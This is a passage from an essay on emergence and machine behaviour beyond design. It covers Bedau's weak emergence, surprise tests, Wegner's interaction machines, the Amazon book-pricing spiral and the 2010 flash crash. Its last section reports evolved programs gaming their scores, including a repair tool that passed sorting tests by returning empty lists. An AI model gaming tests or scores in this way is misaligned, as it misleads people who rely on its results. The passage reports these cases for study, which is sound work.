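Strong emergence, in the version that Bedau takes from the philosopher Timothy O'Connor, means that a whole has a property that directly influences how its parts behave, and that this influence does not come from the powers of the parts. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim notes that most early emergence theorists, such as C. D. Broad, had something like this in mind, since they thought emergent properties were real and had causal power. If gliders were strongly emergent, a cell in a glider's path might come alive even when the rule, applied to its eight neighbours, would leave it dead.

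Strong emergence never occurs in the Game of Life, where the two rules and the starting pattern determine the state of every cell. Bedau accepts that strong emergence is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic". He adds that its recent defenders kept citing the same few scientific papers, most of them about twenty-five years old. Samuel's charge of believing in magic would be fair against anyone who claimed that an ordinary program was strongly emergent.

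A lone glider's movement is not weakly emergent either, because its position can be predicted without simulating every step. Its pattern repeats every four steps, one row lower and one column further right, so after four million steps it will be a million rows lower and a million columns further right.

The R pentomino, which also has five living cells, is very different. It starts like this:

```
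. # #
# # .
. # .
```

The R pentomino, a five-cell pattern in Conway's Game of Life, spreads irregularly, scattering debris and releasing gliders. If it kept releasing them, it would grow forever. According to Bedau, the only known way to find out whether it would was to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, and apart from the escaped gliders, what remains just fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau therefore counts its limited growth as weakly emergent.

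He says the same about whether a random pattern will soon produce a glider. In one of his examples, a glider was forming by step 26, and in another none had appeared by step 115. A researcher can run many random patterns, measure how often gliders appear, and state the result as a law, but cannot derive it directly from the two rules.

Weakly emergent behaviour can still be what somebody expected. Norman Packard built a model in which simple agents search a grid for resources, and their genes determine how they respond to what they sense. Bedau and a colleague gave each agent an extra gene for its own mutation rate. They hypothesised that evolution would push this rate towards a band between roughly one in a thousand and one in a hundred, where the population could try new strategies without losing its good ones. The rates usually did fall into that band. When the researchers scrambled all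 the agents' sensing and movement genes partway through one run, the average mutation rate rose sharply and later fell again, as the hypothesis implied.

Bedau counts these results as weakly emergent because nobody could derive them from the rules for individual agents without running the model. The researchers had a good idea of what would happen, partly from earlier runs with fixed rates, but they had not derived it from those rules.

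Bedau admits he has no proof that determining the R pentomino's fate requires simulation. He relies on empirical evidence, which presumably includes the fact that nobody has found a shortcut. That is reasonable, but a mathematician could later find a shortcut and show that a supposedly emergent property never was one.

The definition is also broad. Bedau concedes that a knife's ability to slice bread may be weakly emergent relative to its molecules. Whether the R pentomino has an odd or even number of living cells at step 900 is probably weakly emergent too, though hardly anyone would call it emergent. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* also requires the system's macrostates to be algorithmically compressible, meaning roughly that some description of them is shorter than a full list. This would exclude large-scale states without a pattern. Bedau accepts that weak emergence is common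 and says scientists should look for the interesting cases.

### Design, observation and surprise

In 1999, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a less formal test. They worried that researchers were using "emergent" for anything unexpected, and they took Turing's conversation test as their model for dealing with a word that nobody could define. A system passes if it meets three conditions:

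1. **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts in one language, L1.
2. **Observation.** An observer who fully understands the design describes the running system's large-scale behaviour in another language, L2.
3. **Surprise.** The link between the two is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

They add that, because people are easily surprised, what matters is how hard it is for the observer to close the gap between the two descriptions.

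For the glider, L1 is about living neighbours, and L2 is about a shape that travels diagonally. Someone who knows the two rules will probably be surprised when they first see a glider. Once they have worked through the four steps by hand, they can explain the movement completely, so for them the glider no longer seems to pass the test.

In a well-known program from 1987, each artificial bird steers to avoid crowding its neighbours, match their heading and stay near their average position, and the flock parts around obstacles and rejoins. Ronald and colleagues think this flocking was clearly emergent when it first appeared but may no longer be, because the technique has become common in computer graphics. A robot that follows walls fails the test outright, since anyone who knows that it seeks walls and avoids obstacles can work out what it will do. A simulated ant still passes. It repaints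 each square it lands on and turns left or right according to the square's colour, but after thousands of moves it starts building an endless, regular "highway".

An ordinary bug might arise in a bank's program that pays 1% interest a year in daily instalments and rounds each instalment down to a whole penny. On a balance of £364, a day's interest is just under a penny, so the saver earns nothing all year instead of about £3.64. The programmer wrote about rates and rounding, while the complaint is about savers with small balances who earn nothing, and the programmer is surprised. But a minute's arithmetic shows how the rounding wipes out the interest, so the bug fails the third condition.

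The test's result does not depend on whether anyone wanted the behaviour. It would be the same if the bank had meant to pay small savers nothing. A bug might well pass if it arose from thousands of interacting programs and engineers still could not explain it after months of work.

Ronald and Sipper, two of the test's inventors, later emphasised more the difference between surprise that fades and surprise that persists. In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, they imagine an engineer who trains a neural network to recognise troublemakers' faces at the entrance to a city hall. It recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3% on its first day in use. She discovers that the lighting is different, but she can't explain the failure in terms of the network's connections and weights, and all she can do is retrain it.

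The gap exists even when such a system works. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) describes an engineer who uses simulated evolution to produce a robot that clears rubbish from an office floor. The robot clears 72% of it, but she cannot fully explain how. Ronald and Sipper call her reaction "unsurprising surprise", as though she "were planning [her] own surprise birthday party". A mail cart that follows a painted line produces no surprise. "Surprising surprise" is being taken completely aback, which is nearly always unwelcome in engineering.

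In unsurprising surprise, the engineer foresees what the system will do but cannot explain how it works. She evolved the robot to collect rubbish and expected it to do so. Amodei says the makers of trained models cannot explain how their models work either. Ronald and Sipper think that such gaps in understanding may close after years of experience, and that until then engineers should test these products much more strictly than conventional ones.

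### Emergence relative to a model

Peter Cariani, who studies theoretical biology and hearing, also makes the observer central, but his test for emergence uses prediction instead of surprise. As Soler-Adillon (2015) explains in *Emergence as Self-organization and as Generation of Novelty*, the observer first lists a system's possible states and how it moves between them, then uses this model to predict its behaviour. If the system departs from these predictions, it is emergent relative to the model. Cariani took the basic idea from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen.

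*Strategies for creating new informational primitives in minds and machines* (Cariani, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of emergence. Novelty is combinatoric if the observer can still follow the changed behaviour using the model's existing categories, and creative if the observer needs new ones. An earlier paper, *L'émergence de nouveaux signaux primitifs dans les systèmes neuronaux* (Cariani, 1997), compares combinatoric novelty to writing new strings of letters and creative novelty to adding a letter to the alphabet.

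Channon and Damper (2000), in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, quote the question Cariani wanted to answer: "how can a designer build a device which outperforms the designer's specifications?" Cariani doubts that a closed simulation can do this, because a programmer has to specify every basic symbol and operation, and the program only combines them, however long it runs. Anyone who knows those symbols and operations has a model that the program will always follow unless the hardware fails.

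Soler-Adillon reports Cariani's criticism that artificial-life researchers often built simulations with so many interacting parts that nobody could easily foresee the result, and then credited the result to the program. If that counted as emergence, Cariani argued, virtually every computation would be emergent, and the word would mean only that something had changed.

Cariani thinks a computer can get past this limit if it is connected to something that is not made of symbols, such as sensors and moving parts, continuously varying analogue processes, or people, who can supply new concepts. The most promising device in his classification is a robot that can alter its own sensors. For example, a robot that began with only a camera and built itself a thermometer could respond to a difference between hot and cold that its designer's model did not include.

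The weak point in this argument is the idea of a basic element. *Hamlet* is a new combination of old letters, but someone who describes plays by their characters and plots may need new categories for it. In *The Creation of Novelty in Artificial Chemistries*, Groß and McMullin (2002) accept that a computer model produces nothing interestingly new at the level where each detailed state determines the next. They look for novelty in larger patterns instead, and admit that finding it depends partly on how they choose to describe the model.

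They also distinguish agents with a few behaviours programmed in advance from agents that carry their own programs, which can change while the system runs, as in the artificial-life system Tierra. Agents of the second kind may behave in more ways than any designer could foresee, although they only recombine a fixed set of instructions.

Many people assume that nature, too, follows a few simple basic laws that never change. If fixed rules prevented fundamental novelty, there would then be none in nature either. Cariani can reply that nobody has a complete list of nature's basic elements, whereas a programmer has one for the program. But then nature's advantage over a closed simulation might be only that we don't know physics well enough.

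The result also depends on which model the observer starts with. Suppose someone records only how many cells are alive in a glider. The count is five at every step, so the model predicts correctly until the glider hits something and the count changes. The observer must now track positions as well, which is a new category, even though the program is running just as it did before. Cariani makes an exception for states that are hidden from the observer, and this case falls under it. His criterion is therefore informative only if the observer's initial model was good.

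A good model also changes as observers add each novelty to it. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) therefore proposes judging novelty against the model observers had when the system started. If simulated creatures could only slither at first and later evolved legs, the legs would still count as new even after many legged creatures had appeared. Novelty would then not wear off the way surprise at flocking did.

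### Whether emergence depends on the observer

Whether a behaviour is surprising depends on the observer. Ronald and colleagues accept this, and reply that people build artificial systems in order to watch them, so there is always an observer. This is a fair defence of using surprise to label behaviour in research papers, but a test that depends on the observer is a poor guide to whether behaviour goes beyond design. Graphics programmers got used to the artificial birds, but that did not bring the birds' behaviour under anyone's control. The Lovelace test has a similar defect because it depends on what the designer knows.

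Bedau's definition is supposed to avoid this problem. It refers to what can be derived, but its defenders say this doesn't depend on people's abilities. They compare it to the definition of an irrational number, which is a number that can't be written as a ratio of two whole numbers. The square root of 2 can't be written that way, however good anyone is at arithmetic. Similarly, Bedau says that a being who could calculate enormously faster than we can would still have to simulate the system.

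*Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) disputes this kind of independence. Most computer scientists believe that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed answer is easy to check. If they are right, one observer might be unable to compute in a reasonable time what a system will do, while an equally fast observer succeeds because it started with a short hint.

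The example shows that an observer's predictions depend on the information available to them. It is a weaker objection to Bedau's definition, which depends on whether a shortcut exists, not on who has it. If checking the hint amounts to a quick derivation, the property was never weakly emergent for either observer. The definition remains objective, but people may often be unable to tell which properties meet it.

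A more serious difficulty is that "simulation" has no sharp boundary. Running the R pentomino for 1,103 steps does not show that it will never grow again, because no finite run covers all future steps. To know that, someone has to use ordinary mathematical reasoning, rather than simulation, to recognise that the leftover patterns either stay still or repeat and that the escaping gliders will hit nothing. A defender can answer that the simulation was still indispensable, because nobody knew which patterns to reason about until the run had produced them. That seems right for this case, but in others it will be unclear how much the conclusion depended on simulation.

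The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Futility of Emergence*, a 2007 essay on the website Read the Sequences, that people use "emergence" as an explanation although it explains nothing. If emergent phenomena are whatever arises from the interaction of many smaller things, then everything larger than a quark is emergent. Calling intelligence emergent leads to no new predictions about it. He suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence to see whether the sentence loses anything.

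He does not object to saying that one thing emerges from another, provided that a specific model follows. For example, calling the delivery vans' habit of circling the market square clockwise "emergent" explains nothing, but tracing the habit to the traffic that the first few vans met does explain something. Ronald and colleagues had made nearly the same criticism of researchers who recorded "emergent behavior" without looking for its cause.

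Yudkowsky makes a good point about explanations, but weak emergence was never meant to be one. Calling the R pentomino's fate weakly emergent means claiming that there is no quicker way to learn it than to run the pattern. This claim could be false, and if it is true, anyone who wants to know the pattern's fate should run it.

### Which senses of "beyond design" the definitions capture

Weak emergence is the second of the five senses of "beyond design", in which nobody could have worked out the behaviour without running the system. Packard's model shows that it doesn't imply the first sense, in which the designer did not foresee the behaviour. A strongly emergent system would go further, because even a perfect simulation of its parts would predict its behaviour wrongly, but no known program is strongly emergent.

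The surprise test is close to the first sense when an observer meets a system for the first time. If the surprise persists, the test picks out behaviour that people cannot explain even if they expected it, which is not on the list. Cariani's combinatoric emergence also belongs with the first sense, because the observer made a wrong prediction. His creative emergence is nearer to the fifth, the undesigned entity, because the observer has to add a new kind of thing to the model. But a sensor that a robot builds for itself can be new in this way even if nothing like a pattern or convention has formed.

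None of the definitions quite covers the fifth sense. A glider that forms in a random field is an undesigned entity, even though its movement is easy to derive and no longer surprises anyone who knows the game. If a programmer draws the same five cells on purpose, that glider is designed, but it moves in the same way. Whether an entity is undesigned depends on how it came about, which one cannot always tell by watching it.

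None of the definitions depends on the third or fourth sense, unintended behaviour and a system's own ends. The bank's rounding bug was unintended but not emergent. The rubbish-collecting robot's behaviour was emergent by the surprise test, although it was what the engineer wanted. Gliders and R pentominoes have no ends. Someone who holds the extension view can therefore accept that much of what happens in the Game of Life is weakly emergent.

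## Open systems with no single designer

An open system receives input while it runs from people or programs that its designers do not control. A booking website takes orders from strangers, and a share-trading program reacts to prices that other firms' programs have helped to set. An open system can also consist of parts by many designers, none of whom designed the whole. Few computers in everyday use are as isolated as the Game of Life, in which one person chose the rules that every cell follows and nothing enters the grid from outside once a run has begun.

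### Hewitt's challenge

In *Open Systems*, Hewitt and de Jong (1982) predicted that computer applications would come to depend on communication between separately developed subsystems. Developers would work separately because of competition, cost, distance, and different goals and responsibilities. There would be no "global objects", such as a master list of customers that every subsystem used. The subsystems would have in common only the ability to communicate, and they would keep changing.

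Carl Hewitt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented open systems as a challenge to AI in the magazine *Byte* in April 1985. According to the summary in a later reprint, *The challenge of open systems* (Partridge, 1990), the computers, people and agencies in an open system generally cannot see one another's internal information, so no central authority makes the decisions. Their records also permanently contradict each other, partly because of privacy and partly because nobody can update them all at once. Hewitt thought AI would need methods more like those used to design and manage organisations.

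The contradictions matter because any statement follows logically from a contradiction. *Organizational Semantics* (Hewitt, 1987) gives the example of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. One model of the plant, which describes its emergency shutdown, implies that it is safe on a given day, while another, which describes a meltdown, implies that it is not. A computer that combined the two models could "prove" either conclusion, or any unrelated claim. Hewitt proposes keeping many small models, each consistent in itself, and negotiating between them when a decision is due.

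Hewitt also describes a bank account holding 100. The program pays a withdrawal if the balance covers it and otherwise sends an overdraft notice. One user asks for 70 while another asks for 80. If the request for 70 arrives first, the program pays it and sends the notice to the user who asked for 80. If the request for 80 arrives first, the program pays that one and sends the notice to the user who asked for 70. He points out that nobody can deduce the outcome from the program and the two requests without assuming an order of arrival. The programmer decided what should happen in each order, but neither the programmer nor either user decided the order.

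Suppose a council closes a bridge, and three delivery firms each run their own routing program. All three programs find the same quick detour through a village, and by ten o'clock sixty vans are stuck in its only street. Each program did what its owner wanted with the information available. But nobody designed the three programs as a set, so the jam can't be an extension of a designer's intention for the set.

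The jam can be unintended even though it is just sixty vans, each there because of some firm's intention. A defender of the extension view might point to those intentions, but people can intend their own actions without intending the combined result. Everybody at a crowded party may intend to be heard without anybody intending the din. The philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in 1767 that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". His remark applies to the vans too, and accepting it does not require believing that a machine has ends of its own.

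The defender could also point out that somebody usually designs the rules by which the parts interact. Engineers agree on how computers exchange messages, and a company writes the rules of an online marketplace. These people have some influence over the whole, but the designer of a message format does not write the messages, much as a postal service that limits the size of envelopes does not write the letters.

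### Wegner's claim about interaction

In *The Paradigm Shift from Algorithms to Interaction* (1996, revised 1997), Peter Wegner, a computer scientist at Brown University, made the much stronger claim that interactive systems can do things that no algorithm can. He uses "algorithm" to mean a procedure that takes all its input at the start and then works in isolation until it delivers its output. The standard mathematical model of such a procedure is the Turing machine, which follows a fixed table of instructions as it reads and writes symbols on a tape of unlimited length. Wegner's "interaction machine" is a Turing machine that can also receive input and produce output while it runs.

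Church's thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute any function a person could compute by following a definite procedure. Wegner thinks the thesis no longer holds once "computing" includes interaction.

Wegner's informal arguments are mostly examples. Nobody could drive home by following a list of steps without looking out of the window, because the right steps depend on the traffic. The result of checking a bank balance depends on deposits and withdrawals that the checking operation does not control. He compares an algorithm to a sales contract, which exchanges one thing for another, and an interactive program to a marriage contract, which has to cover whatever happens over a lifetime.

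In one of Wegner's examples, someone who knows no chess plays two masters at once, copying each master's moves onto the other's board, and can expect to win half the games. Wegner describes a machine that works the same way, passing on whatever it receives. He argues that its behaviour is richer than a Turing machine's because it can mimic any Turing machine and can also repeat anything else its surroundings send it.

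Wegner argues formally that no finite tape can represent an interaction machine's input. For any finite tape claimed to contain all the input the machine will ever get, an adversary the machine does not control can send one more symbol that is not on the tape.

Ammon (2009), in *Beyond Turing Machines*, reports a related argument by Wegner that nobody can list all possible infinite input streams. For any numbered list of infinite streams of 0s and 1s, we can build a new stream by flipping the first symbol of the first stream, the second symbol of the second, and so on, and joining the flipped symbols in order. The new stream differs from every stream on the list in at least one place, so the list is incomplete.

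Others had similar ideas before Wegner. Hewitt (1994), in *actors vs church thesis*, responded to the announcement of a talk by Wegner with "Welcome to the club!" and listed two decades of papers by his own group. Wegner replied that he had not known of any explicit discussion in those papers of whether Church's thesis was inadequate. Hewitt and de Jong's description of open systems would be just as accurate even if Church's thesis were true.

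### Where the boundary goes

The chess example looks different if the masters count as part of the system. The two masters are then playing each other, and the machine only copies their moves from one game to the other.

The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, a set of teaching notes, makes this a general objection. Wegner accepts that an algorithm can describe two programs that exchange messages if somebody models them together. But if somebody models only one and treats the other as its environment, the modelled program becomes an interaction machine, which is supposedly more powerful than any algorithm. Only the boundary of the model differs between the two cases. Wegner himself writes that combining interactive systems can produce a non-interactive algorithm.

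In *Are there new models of computation?*, Cockshott and Michaelson (2007) answer the argument about the tape with a practical procedure. Somebody teaches a computer by typing to it and records every keystroke. At the end of the computer's working life, an identical computer receives the recording as its input tape. The new computer goes through the same states and produces the same outputs, although it interacts with nobody. They add that engineers have long tested systems this way.

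The reply can be put in symbols. Let *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on be the inputs in the order in which they arrive. After the *n*th input, the machine's output is

*y*ₙ = *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

where *f* is the rule that its program carries out. An adversary may see *y*ₙ before choosing the next input, and nobody may be able to predict that choice. But the next output is still *f* applied to a finite list of inputs, and a Turing machine can compute *f*. Wegner is right that nobody can list all the infinite streams, but that is a fact about the *x*s. It is equally true of a one-line program that repeats whatever anyone types.

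In *Why Church's thesis still holds*, Prasse and Rittgen (1998) had already objected that Wegner's definition of computability differs markedly from the classical one. They conclude, in a passage that Ammon quotes, that interaction machines "cannot compute non-recursive functions", meaning functions that no Turing machine can compute. One example is determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. An interactive program could give the right answers if someone outside kept supplying them, but that person would deserve the credit.

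That somebody might be a person, and philosophers dispute whether a Turing machine could reproduce everything a person does. If it could not, a model that included the person would not be algorithmic either, so the boundary reply is incomplete. This gives Wegner little support, because any extra power would still come from the person. In 1939 Turing described a machine that could consult an "oracle", an outside source that answers questions no Turing machine can answer. *Practical intractability* (2012) points out that the theory of such machines already gives a rigorous account of interaction, and that a model can express a process better than a Turing machine does without computing more.

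Wegner's later answer relied on something like this distinction. According to *Modelling interactive computing systems* (Martin, Magnaudet and Conversy, 2022), he and his colleague Dina Goldin said in 2008 that they accepted Church's thesis for functions, which turn a finite input into a finite output, and rejected only the stronger belief that Turing machines capture all computation. No function could take a finite amount of information collected before a journey and work out everything a car will need to do to get home safely. Martin and colleagues think some critics misread Wegner, because "more powerful" can mean either computing functions that Turing machines cannot or describing more of what computers do.

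On the second meaning, Wegner's claim is reasonable but much less radical. In *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson calls the claim to have refuted the thesis a "simple misunderstanding". As his title suggests, a Turing machine with a toaster attached can also do something that a plain one can't, but that doesn't refute the thesis.

Wegner did not always keep to the modest meaning. Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin, in *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*, offer a proof that interaction machines can recognise any set of words whatever, including sets that no Turing machine can recognise. The proof works as follows:

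1. Choose any set of words.
2. For each word in the set, build a very simple machine that accepts that word and passes every other word on.
3. Connect these machines in a chain, which may be infinitely long.
4. A word that enters the chain will eventually meet a machine that accepts it if, and only if, the word is in the set.

The chain does what they claim, but somebody has to choose the machines. If the set contains the texts of all programs that never stop, no procedure can tell the builder which machines to include. The choice of machines therefore already contains the answer the chain is supposed to find. The chain also receives outside input only at the beginning, so the proof isn't about open systems in Hewitt's sense.

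### What the designer does not supply

The recording in Cockshott and Michaelson's argument exists only after the first computer has finished, so the designer could not have consulted it beforehand. Strangers had not yet typed most of it. Wegner's claim about extra computing power is wrong, but his observation about driving home still holds, because other people supply many of the inputs *x* to the function *f* that the designer writes.

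Cockshott and Michaelson accept this and quantify it. They measure the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that would produce it. If a computer starts with a blank disk and a start-up chip that holds 2¹⁹ bits (about half a million), and its program never reads anything from outside, the information on the disk and in its output together cannot exceed 2¹⁹ + 1 bits, however long it runs. The extra bit records whether the blank disk began as all 0s or all 1s. A practical computer reads from keyboards and networks, and its disk gradually fills with information that was never on the chip.

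By this measure, Samuel's claim that a machine puts out only what someone has put in is correct for a closed program without chance events, because a short description of the program and its starting data also describes everything it will ever produce. The extension view credits a system's behaviour only to its makers and users, but in an open system other people may also supply part of the input.

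Wegner calls a system open when it does not control its environment. Computations that run at the same time or in different places, he says, can still be algorithmic. Samuel's checkers program illustrates a similar distinction. When it played against itself, the two players affected each other constantly, but this interaction alone did not make the system open, because Samuel had written both players and nothing entered from outside. That changed when visitors played against the program, since he did not control their moves.

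A designer with unlimited computing power but no more information could foresee the behaviour of a closed program, even if it is weakly emergent, because she could simulate it. With an open system, she might simulate her own part perfectly and still not know what will happen, because she does not have the other parts. Ammon makes a related point about the Internet, where people can always add a program that an earlier description left out. A Turing machine could run the new program too, but only after somebody had supplied it.

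Openness comes in degrees. A thermostat receives the room's temperature from outside, but its designer can decide in advance what it should do at every temperature. Wegner writes that an open system can become algorithmic when people constrain its interactions strongly enough. Planning is much harder when the input can take almost any form or depends on what the system has just done.

### Two booksellers

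Two sellers on Amazon's marketplace provided a simple example in 2011, which the biologist Michael Eisen described that April in the blog post *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A member of his laboratory had wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54, while the two new copies were listed at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95.

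Eisen followed the prices and worked out the pattern. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price to 0.9983 times the second seller's. Some hours later, the second seller's program set its own price to 1.270589 times the first seller's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

which is an increase of nearly 27% a day. The day after Eisen's first figures, the prices were about $2.19 million and $2.79 million. After *n* rounds, the higher price is its starting value times 1.2684ⁿ, and ten rounds multiply it by about 10.8. On 18 April, ten days after those first figures, it peaked at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. At this rate a $100 book would pass $23 million in 52 rounds.

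As far as anyone can tell, each program did what its owner intended. The first seller presumably had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut the competition. Eisen guessed that the second had no copy and relied on its many good customer ratings to attract buyers at a higher price. If someone ordered the book, it would buy one from the other seller and keep the difference. Either rule would have worked well enough against a rival with a fixed price. Each rule seems to have relied on the assumption that the rival's price did not depend on its own, and the other program made that assumption false.

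Neither seller foresaw the price of $23 million, and neither intended it, since neither could have hoped to sell the book for that much. But the price was not weakly emergent. Anyone who knew both factors could have predicted it with a pocket calculator, because prices rise whenever the product of the two factors is greater than 1. With the second seller's factor unchanged, prices would have fallen only if the first had charged less than about 79% of its rival's price. Each seller knew only its own factor and could not have worked out the other's with any amount of computing power.

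If one programmer had written both programs and run them on a private computer, the prices would have risen just as they did, and the rise would have been the result of that programmer's silly design. On Amazon, the two programs had different authors, and neither had written the figure 1.2684 or any rule containing it. An extension theorist can still trace each price to a rule that somebody chose, but would not find anyone who intended the prices to climb.

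Somebody eventually noticed, and on 19 April the first seller's price fell to $106.23. The second seller's price soon became $134.97, which is 1.270589 times as much, so the second program was evidently still following its old rule.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down about 4%, fell another 5 or 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was nearly 1,000 points below the previous day's close. The staffs of two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the official account that September, as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. They counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values moments before. Some shares sold for a penny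 or less, and others for as much as $100,000.

The regulators' staffs gave a central role to a mutual fund company's sale of 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company started selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time, and finished in about twenty minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, in which traders had also considered price and time, had taken more than five hours.

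Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms that use programs to buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid large holdings. They soon began to resell the contracts, mostly to one another. In about fourteen seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

Each of the two kinds of program could cause the other to trade more. In an invented example, if 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the fund's program sells 4,500 in the next. If the high-frequency firms then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 100,000, the fund's program sells 9,000, even though no new investor wants to buy. Heavy trading normally means there are plenty of willing buyers, but here the fund's own selling caused part of it.

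CME Group, which owns the exchange where E-Minis trade, disputed how much the fund's sale mattered. It replied that the order made up less than 9% of the volume while it was running, and that the fund sold more than half of the contracts as prices were rising again. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), the economists Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun found from trading records that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, which suggests that their programs were behaving as usual.

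In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of contributing to the 2010 flash crash. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, so that other traders would expect prices to fall, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016. How much he contributed to the crash is doubtful, because he used similar methods on many days without a crash and had switched off his program a few minutes before the steepest fall.

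If the crash extended anyone's intention, it was most likely Sarao's, since he wanted prices to fall. But he wanted a small dip to trade on, not a collapse. The fund wanted protection against losses, and the high-frequency firms wanted small, quick profits. The crash could have required all three, or only two, without any of them intending it.

The dispute is hard to settle because investigators had records of which orders each firm sent and when, but not the firms' programs. To know whether prices would have crashed without the fund's sale, they would need to know how every other firm's program would have responded in that case, and no single person or company had all of that code.

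One part of the episode went as designed. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds because a rush of orders threatened to push the price too far. Prices steadied and then began to recover. Amazon's marketplace evidently had no comparable limit on book prices.

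## Evolved and self-copying programs in artificial life

Each program behind the Amazon prices and the crash of 2010 had an author, although nobody designed the combination. In artificial life systems, even many of the individual programs have no author. They arise over many rounds of copying, in which occasional errors produce new versions and the versions that do better leave more copies.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that evolution in a computer is real evolution, because evolution requires only copying, variation and differences in success. They collected 32 accounts of evolved results that surprised the researchers involved. In some experiments, the researcher wrote a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate, and the computer bred from the high scorers as a horse breeder does from fast horses. In others,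 there was no score, and the programs competed for memory and running time. The difference matters here because a fitness function is a goal written by a person.

### Programs bred for a score

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with a small neural network driving the joints. He hoped they would develop limbs or move like snakes, and he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Early on, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high average speed. Some travelled further by turning somersaults as they fell. Sims had to change the simulation to start scoring only after each creature had finished toppling.

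GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them and scoring each version by how many tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

In both cases the score served as the specification but failed to capture the intention, as it did when the van crossed the timber yard. A defender of the extension view can say that the researchers stated their wishes badly, but stating them better can be difficult. Lehman and colleagues describe a project in which physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and used their own well-tested energy model as the score. The winning arrangement had all the atoms at the same point in space. The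 physicists corrected the model, but the next result with an excellent score broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

Evolution can also reach a goal that people want by means they would not have considered. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can reset. He used a ten-by-ten corner of cells, which a string of 1,800 bits described. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the signal would have made this easy, but Thompson did not provide one. The tones were some hundred thousand times slower than the cells, which respond within a few nanoseconds, and many people thought the task could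 not be done.

Thompson's computer started with fifty random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored it by how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. The best string passed unchanged to the next generation, and the other 49 were altered offspring of the better strings. None of the first fifty circuits could do the task at all. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the best circuit's behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. The experiment ran for two to three weeks while Thompson worked on something else.

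To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many as he could without affecting the circuit's behaviour. The circuit needed only 32 of the hundred cells. A few of these had no connected path to the circuit's output, and fixing one of them severely degraded the circuit even though that cell's output was not connected to anything. He suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

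The circuit also depended on temperature. Thompson reports that it worked perfectly over the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, but became slightly unreliable when he heated the chip with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening. Lehman and colleagues describe a stronger dependence, saying that it worked only in the conditions of the laboratory. When Thompson moved the best design to another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%, and another hundred generations restored perfect performance.

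The chip's makers meant the cells to act as logic gates, which switch between 0 and 1, and engineers normally follow rules that keep them doing so. Thompson deliberately left those rules out. A simulation of his circuit as a set of logic gates would therefore have omitted some of the effects that made it work. In this respect the circuit goes further beyond its designers' model than the R pentomino, whose fate anyone can discover by applying the two written rules. The circuit also fits Cariani's view that novelty can come from connecting a program to physical materials. But like the router's shorter route, it was unforeseen but still intended, because Thompson wanted a tone detector that made free use of the silicon's physical behaviour.

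Breeding for a score can also favour features that the score doesn't measure. In early experiments on evolving programs, the programs kept growing until the computer ran very slowly, even though nobody had asked for long programs. Much of their code did nothing. A random change to idle code does no harm, so programs with a lot of it were more likely to have offspring that still worked. Lehman and colleagues say that evolution has its own "agenda", distinct from the programmer's, although the word wrongly suggests a planner.

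### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray wanted to evolve programs without scoring them. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he argues that selection by preset criteria can never be as creative as natural selection, and that synthetic life should evolve structures or processes "not designed-in or preconceived by the creator". His system, Tierra, simulates a computer, so its programs are only data on the real machine and cannot spread to other machines. Its memory, which he called the soup, held about 60,000 instructions.

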